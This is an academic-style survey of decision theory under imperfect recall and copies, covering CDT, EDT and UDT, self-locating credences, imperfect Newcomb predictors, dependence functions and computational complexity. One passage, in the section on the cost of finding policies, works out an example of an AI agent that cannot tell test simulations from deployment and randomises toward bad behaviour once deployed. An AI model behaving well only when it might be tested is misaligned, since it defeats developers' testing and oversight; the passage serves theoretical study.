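| First bet | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Second bet, Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
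| Second bet, Tuesday | no bet | +9 | +9 | no bet |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The four sequences of rooms are equally likely, so the first bet gains 1 on average and Beauty takes it under either decision theory. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. This rules out only the sequence "black, grey". Each of the other three contains one white room, so halfers and thirders agree that each has probability 1/3. A CDT agent expects $\tfrac23\cdot 9-\tfrac13\cdot 24=-2$ from the second bet and refuses it. An EDT agent reasons that if she accepts in a white room she also accepts in a black one, so she expects to win the bet twice whenever she wins it at all:

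$$\tfrac23\cdot 18-\tfrac13\cdot 24=4.$$

She accepts, and by the same reasoning she also accepts in a black room, so she is certain to lose 2.

Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased selection of cases. The EDT agent in the white room takes into account what she would do in a black room, but she has already ruled out "black, grey", the only sequence in which accepting in a black room would cost her money. Calculated before she sees any room, always taking the second bet loses 3 on average.

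This also explains why Rachael Briggs's proof that evidential halfers are safe does not apply to Conitzer's variant. Briggs assumed that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Under that assumption, an evidential halfer makes two mistakes by a causal thirder's standards, and they cancel exactly. She counts the effects of her act once for each waking, and she gives no extra credence to worlds with more wakings. In Conitzer's variant, Beauty still counts her act twice, but only one waking in each history matches what she now sees, so there is no second mistake to cancel the first.

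An EDT agent could avoid the loss by holding her black-room choice fixed, as Oesterheld's formula does. She would then expect the bet to lose her 2, so she would refuse it. Conitzer considers this unreasonable. If we see Kim treat someone on her left kindly, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. The story can also include doctors who have examined Beauty and found that a room's colour doesn't influence her decisions. The loss doesn't require perfect correlation. Beauty still accepts the bet if she is 99 per cent sure that she would choose alike in both rooms.

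Oesterheld acknowledged that his theorem fails once an EDT agent takes such correlations into account. He suggested that an agent should identify with everything that is perfectly correlated with it. If Beauty applied this to her wakings, she would treat the white and black ones as a single group when dividing her credence. She would then give the two sequences with a grey room a total credence of 1/2, expect to lose 3 by taking the bet, and refuse it. Conitzer discusses a similar grouping and finds it hard to justify, since it leaves out the grey room only because of which bets the bookmaker offers. Oesterheld could answer that the grouping depends on the correlation, but Beauty's credence in a room's colour would still depend on how she makes decisions.

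The problem also arises without amnesia. In another version, two psychological twins share a bank account, and each wakes only in rooms of her own colour. They have the same preferences, neither knows whether the other is awake, and the same bets cost them 2 in every case. Conitzer calls this a serious blow to EDT, but notes that the objection does not seem to apply where an act is evidence about something other than a similar decision, such as a lesion in the agent's brain.

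An EDT agent who conditions on what she sees may get stuck on "always A" at the red and blue lights if she ignores correlations between different observations. If she takes them into account, she chooses B there but loses money to Conitzer's bookmaker.

### Dai's ordering and the two versions of UDT

Demski had combined Taylor's and Oesterheld's results into the equation CDT+SIA = EDT+SSA = UDT 1.0, which he shortened to "CDT=EDT=UDT" for the title of his post. Dai objected that the three differ in how well they coordinate an agent's instances, and proposed the order

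$$\text{UDT 1.0}>\text{EDT+SSA}>\text{CDT+SIA}.$$

CDT with SIA can't even coordinate instances that see the same thing, as his version of the absent-minded driver shows. EDT with SSA can coordinate those instances, but not ones that see different things. UDT 1.0 can probably also coordinate some instances that see different things.

In UDT 1.0, Dai's original 2009 proposal, the agent conditions on its output but not on its input. It can therefore treat its choice as evidence about how it responds to other inputs, without ruling out the histories in which only those inputs occur. In Conitzer's problem, an agent who expected to make the same choice in both rooms would calculate a loss of 3 from the second bet and refuse it.

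But a UDT 1.0 agent still chooses one output at a time, and each choice depends on what it expects its other outputs to be. In an example from LessWrong's article on UDT, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers it \$10 or \$20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen the other amount had the coin landed the other way. This is the game with the red and blue lights, with the payoffs multiplied by ten.

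Suppose the agent sees heads. Let $c$ be the probability that it would choose \$20 after tails, given that it chooses \$20 now, and let $d$ be the probability that it would choose \$10 after tails, given that it chooses \$10 now. UDT 1.0 compares $20c$ with $10d$. If the agent is sure that it would make the same choice after tails as it makes now, it chooses \$20. If it is sure that it would choose \$10 after tails whatever it does now, it chooses \$10.

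Dai corrected this in UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. It always takes the \$20, because the mapping that takes it in both places is worth the most. Taylor's ex ante optimal policy is what UDT 1.1 chooses when the outputs are action probabilities.

Correlation does not always make up for the difference. In the problem that led Dai to UDT 1.1, two copies of an agent receive the numbers 1 and 2, and each chooses A or B. Together they earn \$20 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. An agent who is certain that the copies will choose alike expects \$0 from either act, so UDT 1.0 gives it no guidance. An agent using UDT 1.1 can choose the mapping "A for 1, B for 2". The opposite mapping is just as good, so the copies must break the tie in the same way, which they do because they run the same program.

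One reply was that UDT 1.0 could also solve this problem if the part of the agent that predicts the consequences of its outputs predicted \$20 for A in copy 1 and \$20 for B in copy 2. Another participant called this cheating, because it assumes that the agent already has the right predictions. The objection seems fair, since Dai's driver also does the right thing if he starts with the right expectations. UDT 1.1 is an improvement because it does not need them.

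### The cost of finding each kind of policy

UDT 1.1 has to search whole policies, and the number of deterministic policies alone grows exponentially with the number of observations. In finite game trees, the ex ante utility is a polynomial in the action probabilities, and Tewolde and colleagues describe the three standards in terms of this polynomial. An ex ante optimal policy is a global maximum. An EDT+SSA policy is a blockwise maximum, where the probabilities at each observation are optimal given the probabilities at all the others. A CDT+SIA policy need only be a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum.

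The difficulty of finding such policies also depends on the precision required. The table combines results from that paper and *Imperfect-Recall Games*.

| Policy | To very high precision | To moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante optimal | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| EDT with SSA | PLS-complete if the number of acts per observation is bounded | Efficient if the number of acts per observation is bounded |
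| CDT with SIA | CLS-complete | Efficient |

For the optimal policy, the task is to decide whether any policy reaches a given utility. For the other two rows, it is to find a policy that passes, since at least one always exists. PLS contains problems that one can solve by making improvements until none is left, though this may take a very long time. CLS, a class of similar problems about smooth functions, lies within PLS, and researchers believe it is smaller. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. If the number of acts is unbounded, EDT+SSA policies are hard to find even to moderate precision, unless NP equals a class called ZPP, which most researchers doubt.

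The 2023 paper proved that the CDT+SIA problem is in CLS, but only for games where each observation the player ever makes has a known positive lower bound on how often she makes it. It needed this restriction because its test divided by the expected number of visits, and dividing by a tiny number magnifies errors. The 2024 paper removes the restriction by leaving out the denominator, as Taylor had done.

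A CDT+SIA policy is also easier to check than an EDT+SSA one. In the causal test, the value of a mixture of acts is the average of their values, so comparing the acts one at a time is enough. In the evidential test, a mixture can be better than every act in it, as in the game with L, C and R. The difference disappears if no history contains the same observation twice. If there is only one observation in the whole problem, the EDT+SSA policies are exactly the optimal ones.

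*Imperfect-Recall Games* raises the question of whether these results make CDT more suitable for agents with limited computing power. By these results, CDT with SIA is the standard that takes the least computation to meet, but this is partly because some bad policies meet it. Deciding whether some CDT+SIA policy reaches a given ex ante utility is NP-hard, because the best CDT+SIA policy is the optimal policy.

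In the 2026 benchmarks, Tewolde and colleagues report results for a randomly generated problem with about 35,000 nodes and payoffs between 0 and 1. A commercial solver had found a policy worth 1.00 when its time ran out, while the faster methods settled on policies that pass the causal test and are typically worth between 0.92 and 0.95. Across all 61 problems, the most successful of these faster methods matched about 74 per cent of the time the best value found by any method, and ordinary gradient descent did so 44 per cent of the time. Tewolde and colleagues also construct problems in which gradient descent finds the optimum while regret matching does arbitrarily badly, and others in which the reverse happens.

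One of the paper's examples concerns an AI agent whose developers test it in simulations before deploying it. Suppose that they simulate it up to twice, running each simulation with probability 4/5, and that it gets nothing if it behaves badly in either one. Once deployed, it gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. It cannot tell whether it is in a simulation. If it behaves well with probability $g$, its ex ante utility is

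$$(0.2+0.16g+0.64g^2)(10-9g).$$

Always behaving badly is worth 2 and passes the causal test, because behaving well would gain a weighted 1.6 in the first simulation and lose a weighted 1.8 after deployment. Behaving well about 55 per cent of the time is worth 2.43. But the bad policy is easy to avoid here, since an agent that follows the slope reaches the better one if it starts above about $g=0.02$, whereas Dai's driver would have to start above $p=1/4$.

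## Imperfect predictors and inexact copies

The theorem for exact copies does not directly cover a predictor that is often wrong, or a twin who thinks similarly but not identically to the agent. To see how far the simulation argument extends to such cases, Cooper and colleagues look for self-locating credences with which a CDT agent would accept the ex ante optimal policy, whatever form the correlation takes.

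### A predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time

Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box with probability 3/4 if the agent one-boxes and 1/4 if she two-boxes. One-boxing is worth \$750,000 on average and two-boxing \$251,000. To turn this into a problem with copies, Cooper and colleagues suppose that the predictor first tosses a coin. After heads, it fills the box with probability 1/2. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the copy one-boxes. An agent who always one-boxes finds the box full half the time after heads and every time after tails, which gives the required 3/4.

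This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one choice after heads and two after tails. SIA gives credence 1/3 each to being real after heads, being real after tails and being the copy. One-boxing gains \$1,000,000 for the copy and loses \$1,000 for the real agent, so a CDT agent expects to gain

$$\tfrac13\cdot 1{,}000{,}000-\tfrac23\cdot 1{,}000\approx 332{,}667.$$

Multiplying this gain by the expected number of choices, 1.5, gives \$499,000, the difference in value between the two policies. Under SSA her credence in being the copy is only 1/4, but she still takes one box because she expects to gain \$249,250 by doing so.

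SIA and SSA can disagree about what to do if the predictor is worse. Suppose that it simulates the agent with probability $r$ and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box. It is then right about a deterministic agent with probability $(1+r)/2$. If she one-boxes with probability $p$, her ex ante utility is

$$V_\pi(s_0)=1{,}000{,}000\Big(rp+\frac{1-r}{2}\Big)+1{,}000\,(1-p),$$

with slope $1{,}000{,}000\,r-1{,}000$. One-boxing is therefore the best policy if $r$ is above 0.001, which corresponds to an accuracy of 50.05 per cent.

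A run contains $1+r$ choices on average, so the SIA credence in being the copy is $r/(1+r)$, and the causal gain from one-boxing is

$$\frac{r}{1+r}\cdot 1{,}000{,}000-\frac{1}{1+r}\cdot 1{,}000=\frac{1{,}000{,}000\,r-1{,}000}{1+r}.$$

This changes sign at the same $r$ as the slope. Under SSA the credence in being the copy is $r/2$, and the gain is

$$\frac r2\cdot 1{,}000{,}000-\Big(1-\frac r2\Big)\cdot 1{,}000=500{,}500\,r-1{,}000,$$

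which is positive only if $r$ is above about 0.002. For EDT, suppose that the agent is sure the copy and the real agent choose alike. One-boxing then gains \$999,000 if there is a copy and loses \$1,000 if there is none.

| Pairing | One-boxes if $r$ exceeds | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante optimal policy | 0.001 | 50.05% |
| CDT with SIA | 0.001 | 50.05% |
| EDT with SSA | 0.001 | 50.05% |
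| CDT with SSA | 0.002 | 50.10% |
| EDT with SIA | 0.0005 | 50.025% |

The pairings that gave wrong values for Beauty's bets also give wrong values here, and the errors go in the same directions. The stakes are small, because a causal halfer who wrongly takes both boxes gives up less than \$1,000 on average.

A predictor can also reach the same accuracy by always simulating the agent and then, a quarter of the time, doing the opposite of what the copy's choice calls for. Every run now contains two choices, so the agent has credence 1/2 in being the copy, but the copy's one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by only 1/2. A CDT agent expects to gain $\tfrac12\cdot 500{,}000-\tfrac12\cdot 1{,}000=249{,}500$ by one-boxing. Multiplying this by the two choices per run again gives \$499,000. Under SIA, how the predictor errs affects the agent's credences but not her policy.

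Under SSA, the source of a predictor's errors can affect a causal halfer's policy even when the predictor's accuracy stays the same. Suppose that the predictor is right 50.08 per cent of the time. She takes both boxes if the errors come from skipped simulations, and one box if they come from reversed answers.

### Dependence functions

Both of these predictors fit into Taylor's model, where transitions can be random. Cooper and colleagues change the model to cover other kinds of correlation. In their version, the world contains "dependants", parts whose behaviour may vary with the agent's policy. Each dependant has a dependence function, which takes the agent's policy and returns the dependant's action probabilities. The agent's policy fixes these probabilities at the outset. The process then moves from state to state as before, except that each state belongs to a dependant, which draws an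 action there from its own probabilities.

$D(p)$ is the probability that a dependant does a certain act when the agent's policy does it with probability $p$. An exact copy has $D(p)=p$, as does the real agent, which the model treats as another dependant. If something's behaviour does not depend on the agent's policy, its $D$ is constant. The 75 per cent predictor has $D(p)=\tfrac14+\tfrac12p$, regardless of how its errors arise.

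A dependence function records what the agent expects of the dependant, given that she has a certain policy. It need not describe a causal influence or any mechanism.

### Dorothea and Theodora

The main example in Cooper and colleagues is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Dorothea and Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can cooperate by refusing to testify against the other, or defect by testifying. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and the police wake her twice to ask for her decision. If Theodora defects either time, she counts as having defected against Dorothea. Dorothea cares only about her own sentence, and her utilities are as follows.

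| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Defecting gains Dorothea 2 whatever Theodora does, and Theodora's cooperating twice gains her 3. The twins reason alike, but Theodora is more indecisive and never becomes certain of what to do. If Dorothea cooperates with probability $p$, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each waking with probability

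$$D(p)=\tfrac16+2p^2-\tfrac43p^3.$$

This rises from 1/6 at $p=0$ to 5/6 at $p=1$, passing through 1/2 at $p=1/2$. Dorothea's ex ante utility is

$$V(p)=2(1-p)+3D(p)^2.$$

Nobody in the story is running a simulation. But the formula for $D(p)$ is exactly what would result if Theodora, at each waking, ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and went against it with probability 1/6. At least two of three copies cooperate with probability $3p^2-2p^3$, so Theodora would cooperate with probability

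$$\tfrac16+\tfrac23\,(3p^2-2p^3)=\tfrac16+2p^2-\tfrac43p^3.$$

With this model, Dorothea can apply the causal test for exact copies. There are six copies over the two wakings, and one real Dorothea, so she has credence 6/7 in being a copy. If she is real, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a copy, her choice changes the majority only when the other two copies disagree, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. It then raises the chance that Theodora cooperates at this waking from 1/6 to 5/6. That helps only if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking, with probability $D(p)$, and the benefit is then 3. The advantage of cooperating is therefore

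$$\tfrac67\cdot 3\cdot\tfrac23\cdot 2p(1-p)\,D(p)-\tfrac17\cdot 2=\tfrac17\big[24p(1-p)D(p)-2\big].$$

The expression in square brackets is the slope of $V$, since the slope of $D$ is $4p(1-p)$.

| Probability of cooperating | Ex ante utility | Causal test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Passes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Passes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Passes |
| 1 | 2.08 | Fails |

The best policy, about 0.88, passes, as it must. The worst, about 0.36, also passes, because the slope is zero at the curve's minimum. No single copy can change a unanimous vote, so always defecting passes and always cooperating fails, even though the two policies have exactly the same value.

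Dorothea should sometimes defect because Theodora is indecisive. If Theodora were an exact copy, with $D(p)=p$, the ex ante utility would be $2(1-p)+3p^2$, and always cooperating would be best, with a value of 3. With three votes, one copy's defection does almost no harm when the others nearly always cooperate, so Dorothea can defect about one time in eight and lose little utility.

### What simulations can reproduce

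Simulations can reproduce a dependence function exactly if and only if each of the dependant's action probabilities is a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities that one can write with no negative coefficients. The largest number of probabilities multiplied together in a term is then the number of copies needed. Theodora's function has a negative coefficient as it stands, but by using $1-p$ as well as $p$ one can write it as

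$$\tfrac56p^3+\tfrac52p^2(1-p)+\tfrac12p(1-p)^2+\tfrac16(1-p)^3.$$

Each term corresponds to one possible result of the vote.

Some simple functions do not meet the condition. Suppose that a dependant cooperates with probability $4p(1-p)$, so it is certain to cooperate if the agent tosses a fair coin and certain to defect if she is deterministic. However many copies there are of an agent who tosses a fair coin, they will sometimes all do the same thing. The dependant would then have to defect, because they look just like copies of a deterministic agent, so it could not be certain to cooperate at $p=1/2$. Cooper and colleagues show that, with two acts, a non-constant polynomial meets the condition exactly when the dependant is never certain to take either act while the agent is randomising.

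The second version of the twins' story shows what to do when no exact model exists. Dorothea takes a drug too, which makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, so she cooperates with probability $0.8p+0.1$ overall. She expects Theodora to cooperate at both wakings with this same probability, which means that Theodora cooperates at each one with probability

$$D(p)=\sqrt{0.8p+0.1}.$$

The ex ante utility is $2(0.9-0.8p)+3(0.8p+0.1)=2.1+0.8p$, so Dorothea should always cooperate. No finite number of copies reproduces a square root, because a square root is not a polynomial.

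Many copies can come close, however. Suppose that Theodora runs $N$ simulations at each waking, notes the share $\hat p$ that cooperate and then cooperates with probability $\sqrt{0.8\hat p+0.1}$. As $N$ grows, this approaches $D(p)$. Together with the one instance for Dorothea herself, there are $2N+1$ instances. A copy that cooperates raises the probability of two cooperative wakings by about $0.4/N$, so the advantage of cooperating is about

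$$\frac{2N}{2N+1}\cdot 3\cdot\frac{0.4}{N}-\frac{1}{2N+1}\cdot 1.6=\frac{0.8}{2N+1}.$$

This is positive, and always cooperating is the only policy that passes once $N$ is large enough. A very crude model can be misleading, because always defecting also passes with one or two copies per waking.

Cooper and colleagues prove that this kind of approximation is possible if and only if the dependence function is continuous, and that the best policies in the approximate problems then approach the best policies in the real one. Other policies can approach spurious limits, because the causal test depends on slopes, and a curve very close to $D$ may have many small ripples, each with a flat spot where a policy can pass the test. By choosing the ripples, one can make any policy the limit of policies that pass. However one approximates $D$, though, some sequence of policies that pass approaches the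 set of ex ante optimal policies. Cooper and colleagues think it likely that far fewer policies are limits under every approximation, but they do not work out which ones are.

A third method avoids the limit. For a given policy, one looks for a simulation model that gives the right values of $D$ at that policy and for very small changes to it, without requiring it to be right elsewhere. This works if and only if $D$ is differentiable. At $p=1$ in the second version, one simulation per waking is enough. If the copy cooperates, Theodora cooperates with probability $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.95$, and if it defects, with probability about 0.53. Dorothea then has credence 1/3 in being herself and 2/3 in being one of the two copies, and cooperating has an advantage of

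$$\tfrac23\cdot 1.2-\tfrac13\cdot 1.6\approx0.27.$$

With a different policy, she would need a different model. She must therefore suppose that her policy affects which simulations are run, but her present act does not. Cooper and colleagues consider this acceptable because the causal test only evaluates single departures from a policy that the agent expects to follow.

They also consider leaving out the sampling. A predictor that can read an agent's program might work out her action probabilities directly, and one could suppose that the choice she makes as the predictor's copy passes straight through $D$, as if it were a whole policy. They reject this using a counterexample, a game in which the agent may pay \$1 for one of two boxes or decline. The predictor in effect simulates her four times. If all four copies take the same box, it puts \$3 in the other. If all four decline, it puts \$3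 in a box chosen at random. Otherwise it leaves both empty.

Her best policy is to take a box only about 4.6 per cent of the time and, when she does, to favour one box, say box 1, by 79 to 21. The real agent would rather take box 2, because it is more likely to be full. A copy would rather take box 1 than box 2, because the other three copies are more likely to make that choice unanimous. These preferences balance in the causal test. But if a copy's choice passed straight through $D$, taking box 2 would certainly fill box 1, the box the real agent takes more often. Both the copy and the real agent would then prefer box 2, and the best policy would fail the test.

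### Weighting by responsiveness

Cooper and colleagues finally drop simulations and define credences directly from the dependence functions. They call the rule generalised generalised thirding because it extends SIA, which is generalised thirding. The more strongly a dependant responds to the agent's policy, the more credence the rule gives to being that dependant.

Let $\pi_\varepsilon$ be the policy that mixes a small amount $\varepsilon$ of "always do $a$" into $\pi$. If dependant $j$ has a differentiable dependence function $D_j$, one can find a weight $\rho_j$ and, for each act $a$, a set of action probabilities $\tau_j(a)$ such that

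$$D_j(\pi_\varepsilon)\approx D_j(\pi)+\varepsilon\,\rho_j\,\big[\tau_j(a)-D_j(\pi)\big],$$

with an error that is negligible compared with $\varepsilon$. As the agent's policy moves towards $a$, the dependant's policy moves towards $\tau_j(a)$, at $\rho_j$ times the rate. For an exact copy one can take $\rho_j=1$ and let $\tau_j(a)$ be simply $a$. For a contrary twin who does the opposite of whatever the agent does, the weight can also be 1, and $\tau_j(a)$ is the other act.

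If $j(s)$ is the dependant that acts in state $s$, the credence in being at $s$ is

$$\frac{\rho_{j(s)}F_\pi(s)}{\sum_{s'}\rho_{j(s')}F_\pi(s')},$$

where $F_\pi(s)$ is still the expected number of visits. An agent who considers doing $a$ supposes that, if she is dependant $j$, the result will be an act drawn from $\tau_j(a)$. The slope of the ex ante utility towards "always do $a$" is then

$$\sum_s\rho_{j(s)}F_\pi(s)\,\big[Q_\pi(s,\tau_{j(s)}(a))-V_\pi(s)\big],$$

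where $Q_\pi(s,\tau)$ averages the values of the acts using the probabilities in $\tau$. This is the formula for exact copies with the weights added. A policy therefore passes the causal test with these credences if and only if no such slope is positive, and every ex ante optimal policy passes.

The weight can be any number large enough for $\tau_j(a)$ to consist of probabilities. Doubling it halves the difference between each $\tau_j(a)$ and $D_j(\pi)$, so the product of the weight and the difference stays the same. If simulations can reproduce the dependence, setting the weight to the number of simulations gives the same credences as the simulation model. The second version of the twins' story shows how freely the weight can be chosen. In the table, Dorothea herself has weight 1 and expects always to cooperate.

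| Theodora's weight at each waking | Dorothea's credence in being herself | Gain she expects from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the local model) | 1/3 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 (about the same as 1,000 samples) | 1/2,001 | 0.0004 |

Multiplied by the total weight, the gain comes to 0.8 in every row, which is the slope of the ex ante utility. (Cooper and colleagues use a weight of 0.8 for Dorothea and so arrive at 1/6 instead of 1/5. This counts her only when the drug leaves her clear-headed, which does not quite fit their definition, but it gives the same total.)

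### Beliefs or bookkeeping

The middle column of this table is hard to read as a list of things Dorothea might believe. Changing the weights can make her nearly certain that she is Theodora or nearly certain that she is not, and she cooperates either way. The 75 per cent predictor also allowed two credences, 1/3 and 1/2, but each came from a different account of how the predictor works, and someone who watched it could count the simulations to see which account was right. In Theodora's case there is nothing to count, so the weights cannot match a frequency in the way that Beauty's credence of 2/3 in tails matches the share of her wakings that follow tails.

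Nor can one always read a weight as a number of simulations that might be taking place. Cooper and colleagues give the function

$$D(p)=\frac{16p^4}{1+16p^4},$$

whose slope at $p=1/2$ is 2. A weight of 2 is enough there, but no model that runs two copies on average, or fewer, behaves in the right way. With two copies, each would have to settle the dependant's act alone to produce so steep a slope, and they can't both do that when they disagree.

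Cooper and colleagues require that self-locating beliefs not depend on the utilities, so the agent must use the same credences whether the box contains a million dollars or a bomb. The credences are therefore not simply whatever would yield the desired answer. They also say they want beliefs that justify good policies, not just the policies. They suggest that one should identify with anything that behaves in the right way, which would give the credences a meaning. But this is most plausible for a perfect match, and Theodora does not match Dorothea even in her behaviour.

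The paper's treatment of observations adds to the doubt. Its model leaves observations out, partly because an agent may need to identify with something that sees what she does not. Suppose twins in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours. If each is certain from her shoes which twin she is, she should defect according to CDT, although both would do better if both cooperated. To avoid this, a twin looking at her own red shoes must give some credence to being the one in blue. When the paper does add observations, it applies the weights separately at each one, which still allows such credences. They can be used in calculations, but a person looking at her own shoes wouldn't ordinarily have them.

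A dependence function also reflects all kinds of evidence, including the kind CDT is supposed to disregard. In Neal's example of a predictor that fills the box for everyone or no one, a participant expects a full box with probability 0.8 if she one-boxes and 0.2 if she two-boxes. If the probability varies linearly for policies in between, then $D(p)=0.2+0.6p$. A predictor that simulates her 60 per cent of the time has the same dependence function, so she could have credence 3/8 in being a simulation and take one box. But Neal's predictor only looked at what most people do, and Neal thought it obvious that she should take both boxes.

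How serious this is depends on what self-locating beliefs are for. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes a "pragmatist" view on which beliefs are reasonable if and only if they lead to actions that meet the standards of decision theory. A pragmatist could accept the weighted credences without asking whether anyone is being simulated. The post itself defends the pairing of EDT with rules such as SIA from objections that depend on this view. Conitzer was similarly reluctant to judge Beauty's beliefs by whether they lead to good decisions.

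One could also do without the credences. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* derives the correct decision in Sleeping Beauty and related problems from a small set of principles, without first calculating probabilities about one's location. It finds that the decision depends on whether agents are selfish or altruistic towards each other, as it did for the copy in Newcomb's problem. Dorothea can choose $p$ by maximizing her ex ante utility, $2.1+0.8p$.

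If a predictor runs copies of the agent, an ordinary CDT agent could hold these credences as beliefs, and they give her a causal reason to follow the optimal policy. If there is only a twin or a statistical forecast, the credences are better understood as weights that divide the slope of the ex ante utility among the places where the agent's policy makes a difference. A CDT agent who is sure that she is not her twin has no reason to adopt them.

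### Poisoned wine

Even as bookkeeping, every version of the method needs a dependence function that is at least continuous. Nozick's stipulation that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who decides at random violates this condition, since the chance of a full box drops from 1 to 0 as soon as $p$ falls below 1. A theory of self-locating beliefs could still support one-boxing in this case by giving enough credence to being the prediction. But Cooper and colleagues construct another problem in which no reasonable theory supports the best policy.

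They call a theory reasonable here if it is faithful and not fanciful. A theory is faithful if, whenever an exact copy of the agent exists with positive probability, the agent gives some credence to being that copy and thinks that choosing an act would make the copy more likely to do it. A theory is fanciful if it sometimes gives credence to a state that has no chance of occurring under the agent's policy. Generalised generalised thirding meets both conditions for being reasonable.

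In the problem, an agent has a bottle of wine. The day before, the Demon poisoned it if he predicted any positive probability that she would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100 and not drinking 0. If she drinks with probability $p$, her ex ante utility is $-100p$, so the only optimal policy is never to drink.

Suppose that she expects to follow this policy. There are two places where she might be.

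- If she is somehow the Demon's prediction, nothing she does matters, because the real agent will leave the wine alone whether or not it is poisoned.
- If she is the real agent, the wine is certainly good, and drinking it would gain her 1.

A faithful theory gives her some credence in being the real agent, and a theory that is not fanciful gives her no credence in facing poisoned wine. On balance she therefore prefers to drink, and the optimal policy fails. A fanciful theory could stop her from drinking by giving her a credence above 1/101 that the wine is poisoned if she is real, even though what she knows rules out poison.

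The proof for exact copies fails here because the Demon responds abruptly. With exact copies, when an agent shifts a small probability $\varepsilon$ to another act, the chance that two copies change together is small enough to ignore. But the Demon switches from never poisoning the wine to always poisoning it, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The agent then drinks poisoned wine with probability $\varepsilon$, which lowers her expected payoff by $100\varepsilon$. The test measures the effects of her change and the Demon's separately, and neither does any harm without the other.

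A Demon that relied on samples could not do this. Suppose that it runs $N$ simulations and poisons the wine if any of them drinks. The ex ante utility is then

$$p\,\big[101(1-p)^N-100\big].$$

With 100 simulations, the best policy is to drink with a probability of about 1 in 20,000, and this policy passes the causal test with SIA. As $N$ grows, the best policy approaches never drinking. So the conflict arises only with a Demon that can distinguish a probability of exactly zero from every positive probability, perhaps by reading the agent's program.

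A further result drops the requirement that the theory not be fanciful. It uses staircase-shaped dependence functions, which approach $D(p)=p$ as the steps become smaller. On any one step, small changes to the policy do not affect the dependants, and that step is the best for a range of utilities. Since the agent's credences cannot depend on the utilities, policies on the step can pass throughout this range only if she thinks her choice of act has no effect. A theory that accepts the best policy in all these problems must therefore accept every randomising policy in them, good or bad.

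### Copies that share a coin

The model also assumes that once the policies are fixed, each dependant makes an independent random draw whenever it acts. Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is essential with a simpler version of the game with two boxes. The agent may again pay \$1 for a box. The predictor runs one simulation of her and puts \$3 in the box the simulation does not take, or in a random box if the simulation declines.

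If the copy and the real agent randomise independently, the best policy, and the only CDT+SIA policy, is to always take a box, choosing each one half the time. The real agent then finds the \$3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average.

Now suppose that their random choices always match, perhaps because the simulation reproduces the agent's coin as well as the agent. Whenever she takes a box, the copy has taken the same one, so that box is empty. She loses \$1 on every purchase, so the best policy is to decline.

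A CDT agent with any nonzero credence in being real will not decline, whatever her other self-locating credences are. If she expects to decline, she thinks that the copy declined too and that the \$3 is equally likely to be in either box. Taking a box is then worth 50 cents to her if she is real, and makes no difference if she is the copy, because the real agent will decline anyway. More generally, whatever she believes about the copy's choice, the box it is less likely to have taken contains the \$3 with probability at least 1/2, so buying that box looks better to the real agent than declining.

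## What the model assumes, and problems it cannot express

Taylor's definition makes several assumptions about an agent and her copies, including independent random draws. The table lists seven, with the worked problems that depend on each.

| Assumption | Where it matters |
|---|---|
| A fixed boundary separates the agent from the world | Every problem |
| The modeller marks the copies in advance | Both Newcomb problems and counterfactual mugging |
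| A copy sees what the agent sees | The same three problems |
| Each instance makes its own random draw | The absent-minded driver |
| All instances share one utility function | Both Newcomb problems and counterfactual mugging |
| The agent knows the environment | Every problem |
| The agent knows every logical consequence of what she knows | Every problem, though it does no harm in the simple ones |

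Of these problems, only the absent-minded driver has a best policy that depends on drawing each action separately. If one coin toss settled what the driver did at both exits, he could never continue at the first and leave at the second. His expected utility would then be $p$ instead of $4p-3p^2$, so he should always continue. In the opaque Newcomb problem, the copy's choice and the real agent's choice add separate amounts to the expected utility, so it makes no difference whether their draws match. Counterfactual mugging has only one request in each history, so there is no second draw to match. With transparent boxes, the best policy is to take one box whether the draws are separate or shared.

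An agent can know the environment and still be uncertain about what will happen. Suppose she gives credence $r$ to facing a predictor that simulates her and $1-r$ to facing one that tosses a coin. A chance event at the start can represent this uncertainty, which gives the same environment as a single predictor that simulates her with probability $r$ and otherwise tosses a coin. But this requires listing the possible environments and their probabilities beforehand.

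### Who marks the copies

Taylor notes that translating a decision problem into her model involves "Cartesian" decisions. In Newcomb's problem, the modeler has to isolate the predictor's simulation and treat it as a copy of the agent, and the model's definition contains no rule for doing this.

Suppose a predictor runs a program identical to the agent's, and a modeller has already run that program and found that it takes one box. The modeller could describe the predictor as a machine that always fills the box, and this would be correct about everything that will actually happen. But if the box is always full, the best policy is to take both boxes. If the modeller instead marks the predictor's program as a copy of the agent's, the box is still full when the agent takes one box, but it would be empty if she took both.

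The simple form of UDT used so far does not help with this choice, because it picks the best policy for a given environment without searching that environment for copies of the agent. In Dai's original version, from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an agent facing counterfactual mugging must examine the predictor's program and judge whether her choosing to pay makes it more likely that the program will predict payment. The post assigns this judgement to a "mathematical intuition module" and assumes that the module gets it right. Such an agent would not need anyone to mark her copies, but only because the module would detect how the prediction depends on her choice.

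*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the same gap in causal models. Two identical deterministic agents play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. A causal diagram has no arrow between their choices, although one agent cannot cooperate while the other defects. Taylor's shared policy supplies the missing connection if the modeller already knows about that connection.

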